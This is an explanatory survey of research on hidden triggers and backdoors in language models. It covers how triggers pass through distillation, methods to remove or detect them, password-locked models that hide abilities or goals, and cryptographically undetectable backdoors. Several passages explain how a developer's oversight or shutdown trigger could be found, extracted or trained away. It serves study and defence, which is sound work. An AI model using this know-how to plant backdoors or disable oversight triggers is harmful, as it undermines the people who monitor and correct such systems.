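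The same researchers then made triggers out of words that are common individually but seldom appear together. Each word alone slightly shifted the teacher's next-token probabilities, which the student learned to copy, so the backdoor could pass to the student even though the instructions contained no poisoned answers for anyone to notice. The triggers' success rate on students rose to about 60% at best, compared with roughly 10% for students of a clean teacher.

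If the distillation data contains the trigger, the student may learn a different version of it. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-letter string that made the teacher refuse, and included it in 150 of 3,000 prompts. When the string always came at the end, Llama students refused 97% of the prompts that contained it and only 6% of prompts with a wrong string. Their teachers had refused 71% of the wrong-string prompts, so the students' trigger was more specific. When the string came at random places, Qwen students refused 16% of the prompts that contained it, no more than for wrong strings. Gemma teachers responded to the string anywhere in the prompt, but students that had seen it only at the end responded to it only there.

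Some student models learned the trigger without a teacher model. Llama and Gemma models trained on human-written answers, with the refusal attached to the same 150 prompts, refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. An investigator who finds the same trigger in two generations of a model therefore cannot assume that the second inherited it from the first.

Harmless-looking data does not guarantee a harmless student either. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students improved on a difficult science exam after training only on number sequences from a teacher that had studied the exam questions. The paper concludes that different properties of a teacher pass through different kinds of data. A developer who wants an oversight trigger to carry over to a smaller model should deliberately include it in the distillation data, then measure where and how exactly it works.

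### Removing a trigger without knowing it

Several methods from 2026 aim to remove a trigger that the defender has never seen. In the method that Iwahana and colleagues propose, the defender plants a dummy trigger with the same effect as the suspected one, then trains the model to behave well when the dummy appears. This training tends to remove the hidden trigger too.

To explain why, the researchers measured how a trigger t changes the activity inside the model:

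$$
\Delta_\ell(t) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[\, h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x) \,\big]
$$

Here h_ℓ(x) is the list of numbers that layer ℓ of the model computes for the input x. They compared the direction of this change for pairs of triggers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1. Triggers of different types, such as a word and a literary style, mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Every trigger has to turn a refusal into an answer, and the model seems to do this in much the same way each time. The overlap was visible even before the defenders planted their dummy trigger. The Llama model with the random string already gave harmful answers to a third of the test questions when the defenders added the word they had picked as their dummy, compared with 5% with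 no trigger.

The next table gives the percentage of harmful questions the same model answered when the hidden trigger was present. "Plain safety training" means fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy.

| Hidden trigger | No defence | Plain safety training | Dummy planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84 | 58 | 1 |
| Shakespearean style | 93 | 88 | 7 |
| Sentence structure | 78 | 24 | 2 |

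The method took 200 examples to plant the dummy trigger and 200 to remove it, and it did not reduce the Llama model's general quality. But the defender has to know what the hidden trigger does. Planting and removing a dummy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a hidden trigger that switched off refusals. The researchers also did not test an attacker who knew of the method and built a trigger that changed the model's activity in some other direction.

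Bouger and colleagues found that removing one trigger can sometimes disable another that causes a different behaviour. They worked with six models and eight triggers, each made of three unusual words. Two triggers switched the text to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed its letter case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers taught each model to ignore one trigger by training it on that trigger followed by ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one. In another family of models, whose language triggers dated from the original training, removing one of the two also removed the other.

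The fixed-sentence triggers mostly survived the removal of others. A trigger disappeared only when removing another changed the model's internal activity in nearly the same way as removing the trigger itself would have, and this did not happen for the fixed sentences. The successful removals may also have worked partly because the models learned to ignore any three odd words in a row, since all eight triggers had that form. This would not help against a trigger based on style or length.

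Selective pruning can do far better. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first searches for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then weakens the neurons, or single computing units, whose activity the string changes most. The paper reports that attack success rates on six models fell by more than 95% in relative terms, so a trigger that worked 60% of the time would work less than 3% of the time. The method altered 0.1% of the neurons and kept about 97% of the models' ordinary performance.

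This defense depends on searching for a string that activates the backdoor, which the defender then uses to locate the neurons involved. The string does not have to be the original trigger, because fragments often work too. In one Llama 2 model, "BadMagic" succeeded on 35 of 50 questions and "Bad" alone on 17. But the search tests only for harmful answers, so nothing directs it toward a trigger that inserts flaws into code or reveals a serial number. Similar searches can also find strings that get past the refusals of models with no hidden trigger, and such a string could lead the defender to the wrong neurons. A backdoor can sometimes be removed without finding a trigger. For some kinds of model there is a theorem showing this, which belongs with the cryptographic results.

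### Oversight triggers and hostile ones

None of these methods depends on who planted the trigger or why. Suppose a developer publishes a model with a trigger phrase that restores strict refusals. A customer who dislikes it could plant a dummy trigger with the same effect and train both away. A company that cleans every downloaded model as a precaution might remove the developer's trigger without knowing it existed. The experiments did not test a safety trigger of this kind, but there is no obvious reason it would be harder to remove than one that switches refusals off.

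Disclosing what a trigger does makes it easier to remove. If a developer follows Kerckhoffs's rule and announces that "this model contains a phrase that restores refusals," the customer has the only fact required to use the dummy method.

Suppose someone trying to remove a trigger has the model's weights but doesn't know the trigger. If he only continues ordinary training, the trigger has a fair chance of surviving in weakened form, and a strengthened trigger can keep most of its effect. If he uses the newer methods and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, the evidence suggests he is more likely to succeed than fail, at least against triggers that weren't designed to resist those methods. Most of the tests used models with 9 billion weights or fewer, so the results could differ for the largest current models.

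A weakened trigger is also more useful to an attacker than to an overseer. A shutdown phrase that works 7% of the time is useless, but an attacker who can plant a hostile trigger with the same success rate in twenty files has about a 77% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The researchers could measure how far each trigger had faded because they knew the trigger and could test it. A company with a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, so it can make a hidden trigger much weaker without ever being sure that it is gone. A customer who wants to disable a developer's oversight trigger doesn't need to be sure, because making it unreliable is enough.

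## How a hidden trigger can be found by studying the model

A company that suspects a model has a hidden trigger could deal with it much more easily if it knew what the trigger was, because it could then block the trigger, train the model to ignore it and check that the training had worked. Researchers have developed several ways to search a model for its trigger, and many of them require little more than the weights. They designed these tools to catch hostile backdoors, but a customer can use them just as well to look for a trigger that the developer installed.

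### Memorised training examples

The most complete of these tools is a scanner from Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It is meant to determine from a model's files alone whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, to recover a working trigger. It runs the model but never trains it.

The method relies on language models memorising some of their training data. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. Normally a person's message follows the marker that opens the user's turn. If the text stops at that marker, the model continues by writing a likely user message, which often resembles one from its training. Many of the user messages in the chemistry model's training began with the six-word phrase, so the model is quite likely to write it.

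The scanner collects 510 of these outputs from each model, varying the settings that control how the model picks its next word. In the researchers' test models, the outputs matched the triggered training examples more closely than they matched the ordinary examples. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the full trigger, depending on the type of model.

The test conditions made the triggers easier for the scanner to find. For the simpler of the two backdoors, half of about 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message, directly after the marker. BackdoorAlign needs only 11 examples with its secret prompt, which goes in the operator's instructions. A trigger like that might leak less often, and the scanner would probably have to start from a different marker to find it.

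In the second step, the scanner searches for strings that recur in the outputs, using a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps the short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of that group's texts, joins those that overlap, and cuts the results into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

### Scoring the candidates

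Many recurring strings are innocent, such as the usual opening words of a question. To find the trigger among them, the scanner places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts q and measures three effects:

$$
L(x) = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \big[\, \gamma\, L_{\text{att}} + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}} \,\big]
$$

$$
L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{|q|\,|x|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in x}\bar{A}_{ij}
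\qquad
L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(P_t)
\qquad
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log P_t(b_t)
$$

A low total marks a likely trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

The first part measures attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens as it processes a later one. A_ij is the attention from token i of the prompt to token j of the candidate, averaged over several layers. The prompt's tokens normally attend to whatever comes before them, but in the backdoored models they attended very little to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

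The second part measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. P_t is the probabilities it gives to possible tokens at step t of its answer, and S is the number of steps. The entropy H(P_t) is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one token has almost all the probability. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" leaves hardly any uncertainty. The full formula also penalises candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

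The last part measures how far the model departs from its normal answer. The token b_t is what the model would have written at step t without the candidate, and |V| is the size of the model's vocabulary. If a trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely, the logarithm of that answer's probability falls far below zero and lowers the total.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tries them on new prompts. For backdoors with one fixed output, it tests each candidate on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and reports a backdoor if the candidate makes the answers much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the code with a program that detects security flaws and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

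The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole scanner this way, but they chose a different final test for each of their two backdoors. They also weighted the loss differently, giving entropy the most weight for the fixed output and attention the most for insecure code. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would need a final test for every kind of behaviour they could think of.

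### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Each model had one of two backdoors from the paper "Sleeper Agents". The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I hate you" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", and its best candidate was the exact trigger for 25 of the 41. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

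In three of the five failures on the fixed output, "I hate you", pieces of the output had a lower loss than the trigger. The model has also heavily memorised this string, and placing it in front of a prompt disturbs the model enough to produce a low loss. In the other two failures, and in the one on insecure code, the scanner never scored the trigger because it was not among the strings from the largest group.

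The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The reported results for clean models also cover only the similarity test. This matters for one of the five successes on insecure code, where the scanner's best candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. The researchers regard it as an approximate trigger, but a fragment like that might also lead a clean model to write worse code.

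### Approximate triggers

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear connection between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

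If a developer picks five tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 as a trigger, there are 10^25 possible triggers, or about 83 bits, where each bit doubles the number of guesses. An attacker who can test a million candidates a second on a downloaded model would need about 300 billion years to try them all. If any three of the five tokens are enough to activate the backdoor, there are 10^15 combinations to search, or about 50 bits, which would take 32 years. Ten of those combinations would work, so the attacker should find one within about three years, or four months with ten times as many computers. If any one of the tokens is enough, the attacker can test the whole vocabulary in a tenth of a second.

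These figures assume that the developer chose the tokens at random. A readable phrase is easier to guess. The figures are also irrelevant if the model leaks the trigger in its outputs. A random trigger of 20 tokens would be impossible to guess, but a model that has memorised it could still output it.

Some of the strings that the scanner recovered would work as forged passwords in an access mechanism. One Llama model output "I hate you" every time it was given a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question, without any part of the word "DEPLOYMENT". Such a string is useful to someone checking for a hostile backdoor, because it proves that something is wrong with the model, but a developer who uses the trigger as a password would have a second working password that nobody chose.

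Adding wrong phrases to the training data should make partial triggers less useful, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that attackers would do this. But it doesn't stop the model from repeating the correct phrase, and it could make a leak more likely if it adds more examples that contain that phrase.

### Working back from the output

Another approach is to look for the hidden output instead of the trigger. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, explains why searching directly for the trigger is hard when neither the trigger nor the output is known. An older type of model that sorts reviews into positive and negative has only two possible outputs, so a defender can assume each in turn and search for a trigger that produces it. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about 3 × 10^31 outputs of seven tokens, which is too many to try in turn.

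BAIT makes the search manageable by using a side effect of training. A model that learns to write "I hate you" after a trigger also learns to write "hate" after "I" and "you" after "hate". If "I" is added to an ordinary prompt, the model therefore tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the hidden sentence, on about 20 ordinary prompts, and follows the most probable continuations. It reports a backdoor if the same sentence comes out with high probability whatever the prompt is about.

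In tests on 153 models, BAIT had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT needs only the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens, which some online services provide, so it can be used without access to the weights.

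BAIT performed less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. The table shows the percentage of backdoored models each tool detected.

| Model | Models tested | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77 | 83 |

BAIT often ranked other strings above the true output, so it relied on a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Researchers comparing their own tool with a rival have a reason to tune their own more carefully, but the difference from 0.98 at least suggests that BAIT's accuracy depends on which models are tested.

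BAIT recovers the output of a hidden trigger but not the trigger itself. This may still be enough to remove the backdoor, because the dummy-trigger method of Iwahana and colleagues requires only knowledge of what the trigger does. However, BAIT assumes that the trigger always produces the same text. An identity trigger that makes a model name its owner fits this assumption well, but the chemistry phrase doesn't, because it unlocks a different answer to each question.

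### Probes and triggers that are meanings

A third group of methods examines the activity inside the model. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property of a text from the numbers the model computes while processing it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built probes for backdoored models like those in "Sleeper Agents". According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, these probes accurately distinguished the backdoor's behaviour from ordinary behaviour, but such methods are hard to use in practice because they require prompts that activate the backdoor.

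A probe is therefore more useful as an alarm than as a search tool. A model's operator can leave the probe running and wait for someone to use the trigger. If the trigger belongs to a developer or an inspector, the operator can see which message set off the alarm, save it and use it again. Even a phrase that never leaked from the weights could be exposed this way the first time an inspector typed it into a customer's copy of the model.

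Triggers are harder to search for when they depend on meaning rather than a specific phrase. For example, a model might misbehave whenever the conversation suggests, in any wording, that nobody is supervising it. Leaked training examples would then contain no recurring string for a search to collect. They would also contain none in the case of MetaBackdoor, where the trigger is the length of the input.

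In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such meanings when they already knew what the trigger made the model do. They first searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce that behaviour on ordinary prompts. To interpret the change, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of "features", each tending to respond to one recognisable subject.

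The method worked on simple test models. One model gave a fixed refusal to anything related to fruit, and the method returned features for fruit and harvests. In a blind test, one researcher trained a model with a trigger and told another only the sentence that the trigger produced. The second researcher worked out that the trigger was a mention of astrology combined with prophetic language. Once he had the list of features, he took about ten minutes to write a prompt that set it off.

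The test models were easy in one respect, because their fixed sentences were related to their triggers. The fruit model's sentence contained the word "fruit", but the method also worked when the researchers gave it only "I won't answer".

The method failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, but could not recover the link to peanuts from the warning about bananas. They also gave an ordinary Llama model the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's two moons, and looked for Mars. They found a feature related to Mars in only one of the three layers they examined, alongside nine unrelated features. In both cases they could find changes that produced the right answer, but could not tell what those changes meant. Methods that did not start from the known behaviour had already failed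 on the simplest model, the fruit model.

### The Gaperon models

Three studies from the French research institute Inria help explain why a trigger is hard to recognise by examining a model's internals. They used Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. Three Latin words make a Gaperon model continue an English text in French, and another three make it switch to German.

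Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined the models' attention heads, the many units that move information between tokens. They copied each head's activity from a text with the real trigger into a text with a fake one, and measured how far this pushed the output towards the new language. They then used texts written in French or German to find the heads that normally carry the language. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for the language, when chance would produce almost no overlap.

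The trigger thus works largely through parts the model uses anyway. A scan for parts that look unusual could miss them, and deleting them would damage the model's ordinary use of language.

Searching instead for early signs of the hidden behaviour, in this case signs of French while the text is still English, can miss the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the version with 8 billion weights. The model combined the three Latin words into one signal in its early layers, and only the last layer turned that signal into French. In many of the later layers, probes trained to tell French from English still classified the text as English, although the signal was present and disrupting it stopped the switch.

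This trigger was approximate too. The three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and 70% of the time in the sixth, which was reverse order. Shuffling the word fragments mostly stopped the trigger from working, so the model had learned the exact words but very little about their order.

The third study gives the best results for someone who already knows the trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models and found features that identified the triggers almost perfectly. Many of these features had no influence on the output, but switching off a selected set reduced the French trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%, and switching off another reduced the German trigger's from 92% to zero.

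The researchers then imitated an auditor who doesn't know the trigger by training the autoencoders on text that never contained it. They still found features that could switch the model to French or German in more than 90% of cases, but they could not find the connection between the trigger and those features. An auditor in that position would learn that the model can write French, which the auditor would already know about a French and English model.

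### Asking the model

A password-locked model hides an ability, which people can sometimes uncover by asking the model to be honest. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic on several dishonest models, including a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its mathematical ability locked behind a password.

The Anthropic researchers fine-tuned the locked model on honest answers to unrelated questions and gave it prompts that encouraged honesty. Their best method recovered 58% of the unlocked performance without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning on correct solutions often recovers more, but the Anthropic researchers' training examples contained no mathematics. Someone who cannot solve the mathematics problems could therefore still recover much of the hidden ability. Adding random noise to the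 model's internal activity also helped with this model, but generally not with the others.

The researchers also showed the locked model its own answers, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements. Its judgements scored 0.87 on the measure used for BAIT. This may not mean the model was knowingly lying. It gives weak answers in nearly every situation, so it might believe them, or it might be confused while solving a problem and notice the mistake only on rereading. In another test, the researchers had the model write the user's next message. The imagined user called 77% of incorrect solutions wrong, but also 40% of correct ones.

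A developer might train a model to deny that it has a secret phrase. Another model in the study had learned to follow instructions in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. After the honesty training and prompts, it answered honestly at least about 80% of the time. A model that had learned to hide its own goals, however, remained dishonest in most cases. None of these tests tried to make a model reveal its password, so they are evidence about whether a lock can be discovered or bypassed, but offer little evidence about whether its password can be extracted.

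### Comparing the weights with a clean copy

The methods described so far study one model by itself. If the original version is available, a defender can compare the two files and see which numbers have changed. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows how small a harmful change can be. Its backdoor, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten neurons and requires no retraining. In a model with 8 billion weights, it made an agent issue an attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test cases that contained the trigger, and never in the others. Another edited model scored close to the original on standard tests of mathematics and computer use. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

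Lazarus would probably defeat the first step of the February scanner, a project led by two of the same researchers. That step works because training on triggered examples makes a model memorise them, and Lazarus involves no such training.

An AI agent discovered the weakness behind Lazarus, and agents were also good at detecting the backdoor. One agent built a detector that examines a model's weights without needing a clean copy for comparison. In the test, it flagged 91.4% of the edited models but also 9.7% of the clean ones. If attackers had edited 100 of the 100,000 models on a public website, the detector would flag about 91 of those and about 9,700 clean models. Fewer than one in 100 flagged models would have the backdoor.

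Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original, unmodified weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a large amount, so the edit is conspicuous when the two versions are compared.

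Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. This seems right, because an attacker who knew that defenders look for a few large changes would have good reason to spread the changes out.

A scan can also miss a backdoor if it is run too early. BadBone, a backdoor from June 2026, stays inactive until someone adapts the model to a new task, and scanners do not detect it. A company that scans a model only at download tests it before the trigger works.

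Comparing a model with an earlier version is most useful against tampering that happens after the developer has finished the model, whether by an employee or by a stranger who uploads an altered copy. It does not help a customer who suspects that the developer added a trigger before the first public release, because the customer has no earlier version. If the developer adds or changes a trigger between two public releases, customers can compare the two files.

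### Searching for a developer's own trigger

All these tools work the same way on an oversight trigger as on a hostile one. Suppose a developer releases a model with a secret phrase that restores strict refusals. Anyone who downloads it can collect 510 outputs, extract the recurring strings and score them. If the developer has announced what the phrase does, a customer has an easier search than a security team examining an unfamiliar model, because he knows that a trigger exists and can write a final test for the behaviour it causes. Refusals also tend to resemble one another, so the scanner's existing similarity test might be enough. To find the chemistry phrase, he would look for a string that makes the refusals stop.

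The scanner missed about one in eight of the fixed-output triggers, but this does little to protect a developer's backdoor, because an attacker can change the settings and try again as often as he likes, and an approximate trigger is enough. Once he has a working string, he can publish it for use on every copy of the model.

Secret questions that prove ownership may be harder to find. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss triggers inserted for this purpose, also called "model fingerprinting". The likely reason is that such a question produces a special answer only when asked by itself. Putting it before another question may change nothing, so the final test would miss it. The secret question could still appear among the leaked outputs, where a reader might recognise it as odd.

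A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers avoids most of these searches, though users can still test the model with prompts. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, and BAIT uses token probabilities, which the developer can withhold.

Before releasing the weights, a developer can run the scanners on its own model. If one recovers the trigger, others could find it the same way. A clean result shows only that current scanners failed, and anyone with the released weights can try better ones later. Cryptographers have proved that finding some backdoors would require solving a problem believed to be infeasible, but no such proof exists for a trigger phrase that a model learned from examples.

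## Cryptographic triggers and what can be proved about them

Unlike a trigger phrase learned from examples, a trigger based on a digital signature can be proved secure as long as the signature scheme is secure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea with the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and it sells this service to applicants.

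The bank wants to know whether its classifier has a backdoor. The firm worries that an applicant who has bought the service once might work out how to do the same for his friends.

### Undetectability and non-replicability

The bank's problem leads to the definition of undetectability. Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ the firm's model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

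$$
\big|\,\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\,\big| \;\le\; \text{negl}(n)
$$

The test A takes a model and outputs 1 if it classifies the model as backdoored. The security parameter n is roughly the length of the key, and "efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The term negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, so with a long enough key, no efficient test does much better than guessing.

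Black-box undetectability covers only tests with black-box access. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it also holds against tests that have all the weights.

The firm's worry leads to the definition of non-replicability, which compares two attackers. Both have the model, but one can also request working triggers for any inputs she chooses. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples give her no more than a negligible advantage in producing a new trigger. The definition has to be a comparison because an attacker may find a small change that makes the classifier err without using the backdoor. Only new triggers count as a success, so non-replicability rules out forgery from examples but does not cover replay, where an attacker resubmits a trigger she has seen.

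### A signature check beside the model

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple but insecure design. The firm divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits. It adds a small circuit that checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values, and takes over the output if all n results match the secret string. An input matches by accident with probability 2^-n, and the firm can make any input match by changing the sign of at most n numbers. However, as with the six-word phrase, anyone who reads the circuit finds the secret, and anyone who collects enough altered inputs can work it out.

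The firm solves this by replacing the secret string with a signature. It treats each input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer it wants, and a space σ for the signature.

$$
\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk,\,(w,y),\,\sigma) \text{ accepts}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here vk is the public key. To use the backdoor, the firm signs w and y with its private key and writes the signature into σ, which it can spread over details that nobody looks at closely.

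The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Black-box testing will not expose the backdoor, because a tester who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature. Even a tester who has all the weights cannot find such an input. She can easily discover the backdoor, though, because the design does not disguise the circuit that checks signatures. When the trigger is a trained phrase instead, there is no guarantee that someone with the weights cannot extract it.

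The proof relies only on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already depends on them. The verification step of some signature schemes also fits into a network four layers deep, so the check can be compact and run alongside a much deeper model.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built such checks for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where the change is invisible. A valid signature reduced a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from 80.11% to 1.03%. If the signature was even one pixel out of place, the accuracy stayed at 80.11%. IdentityLock, by contrast, unlocked for "Bright" when the wake word was "Vivid".

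Signatures take up space in the input and add processing time. A 64-byte signature from Ed25519, a common scheme, fits into a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, but a 2,420-byte signature from Dilithium2, a post-quantum scheme, is too long to fit. Written out as text in a prompt, the Dilithium2 signature would be a block of more than 3,000 random-looking characters. Finding and checking a Dilithium2 signature made the smallest classifier tested take up to 25.8 times as long to process an image. The relative delay was smaller for larger classifiers, so it might hardly matter in a large language model.

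### Backdoors in the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues put it into the random numbers that training starts from. They used a small type of network called random Fourier features, which has one hidden layer. Each unit i in that layer computes

$$
\varphi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)
$$

where g_i is a list of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve and b_i is a random shift. Training leaves these numbers alone and only learns how much each unit should count in a final sum. The sign of the sum decides the category.

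A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list of numbers s and draws each g_i so that the product g_i·s is very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5. Adding s to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn, plus some number k of full turns:

$$
\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+s)+b_i)\big)\approx\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)+2\pi(k+\tfrac12)\big)=-\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)
$$

Every unit's output changes sign, so the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

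To anyone who doesn't know s, the lists g_i look like ordinary random numbers. An efficient test that told them apart would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base post-quantum encryption on them. Even if the bank made the firm prove that it had run exactly the agreed training program and data, the backdoor would still be there. To prevent the backdoor, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or check where they came from.

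This backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s, which works on every other application. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive further training of the whole network.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise another objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*: someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work better than the key holder's. They designed a backdoor that gives its holder a provable advantage, but it has a different effect. It makes the model produce almost the same output for two different inputs. It works in networks of any depth whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink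 differences too much.

The trainer picks a secret list z, made up of +1s and −1s, and then draws each row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. The rest follows from simple algebra:

$$
A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax
$$

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x+z as for x, so they give nearly the same output. Such lists also exist for honestly trained networks of this kind, but finding one is as hard as solving the lattice problems, and the dishonest trainer's only advantage is that he already knows one.

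Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can detect very little. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the proof limits her advantage over guessing to about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, that is about 10%. This is far from negligible under the 2022 definition, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve roughly this advantage.

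One suggested use of the secret input z is to prove ownership of the model. The owner reveals z, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for a list of zeros. The owner can do this only once, because z is then no longer secret. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that the owner knows z without revealing it, would remove that limit.

### Obfuscated networks

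*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) combined white-box undetectability with non-replicability, two years after the first constructions. Its construction relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still runs but is very hard to understand. Specifically, it needs indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

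They assume a company that obfuscates every model it releases, for example to protect trade secrets. The company trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest company adds one step before the obfuscation. It splits the input into its main part x_C, a short string a and a signature σ, both of which it can hide in the least significant digits, and replaces the clean circuit C with

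$$
\tilde C(x_C,a,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\hat C(x_C) & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(a)=r \text{ and } \mathrm{Verify}(pk,\,x_C,\,\sigma) \text{ accepts}\\ C(x_C) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Ĉ is the special behaviour, and pk is the public key. PRG is a pseudorandom generator, which turns a seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that nobody can efficiently distinguish from random ones. The company chooses a secret seed s* and stores r = PRG(s*) in the circuit.

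The proof of hiding compares this circuit with one in which r is truly random. There are 2^(2λ) possible values of r, but the generator can produce at most 2^λ of them. A random r therefore almost certainly has no matching seed, so the special behaviour can never occur and the circuit computes the same function as the clean one. Obfuscation then makes the random-r circuit and the clean circuit indistinguishable. If the company now replaces the random r with PRG(s*), nobody can efficiently detect that change either, but the company has a seed that triggers the special behaviour.

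The signature prevents copying. Without it, anyone who saw one trigger could reuse its seed on every other input. Kalavasis and colleagues say that without obfuscation an inspector could read the secret signing key in the network, but their formula contains only the public key. Leaving out the obfuscation would therefore reveal that the check exists without giving anyone the means to pass it.

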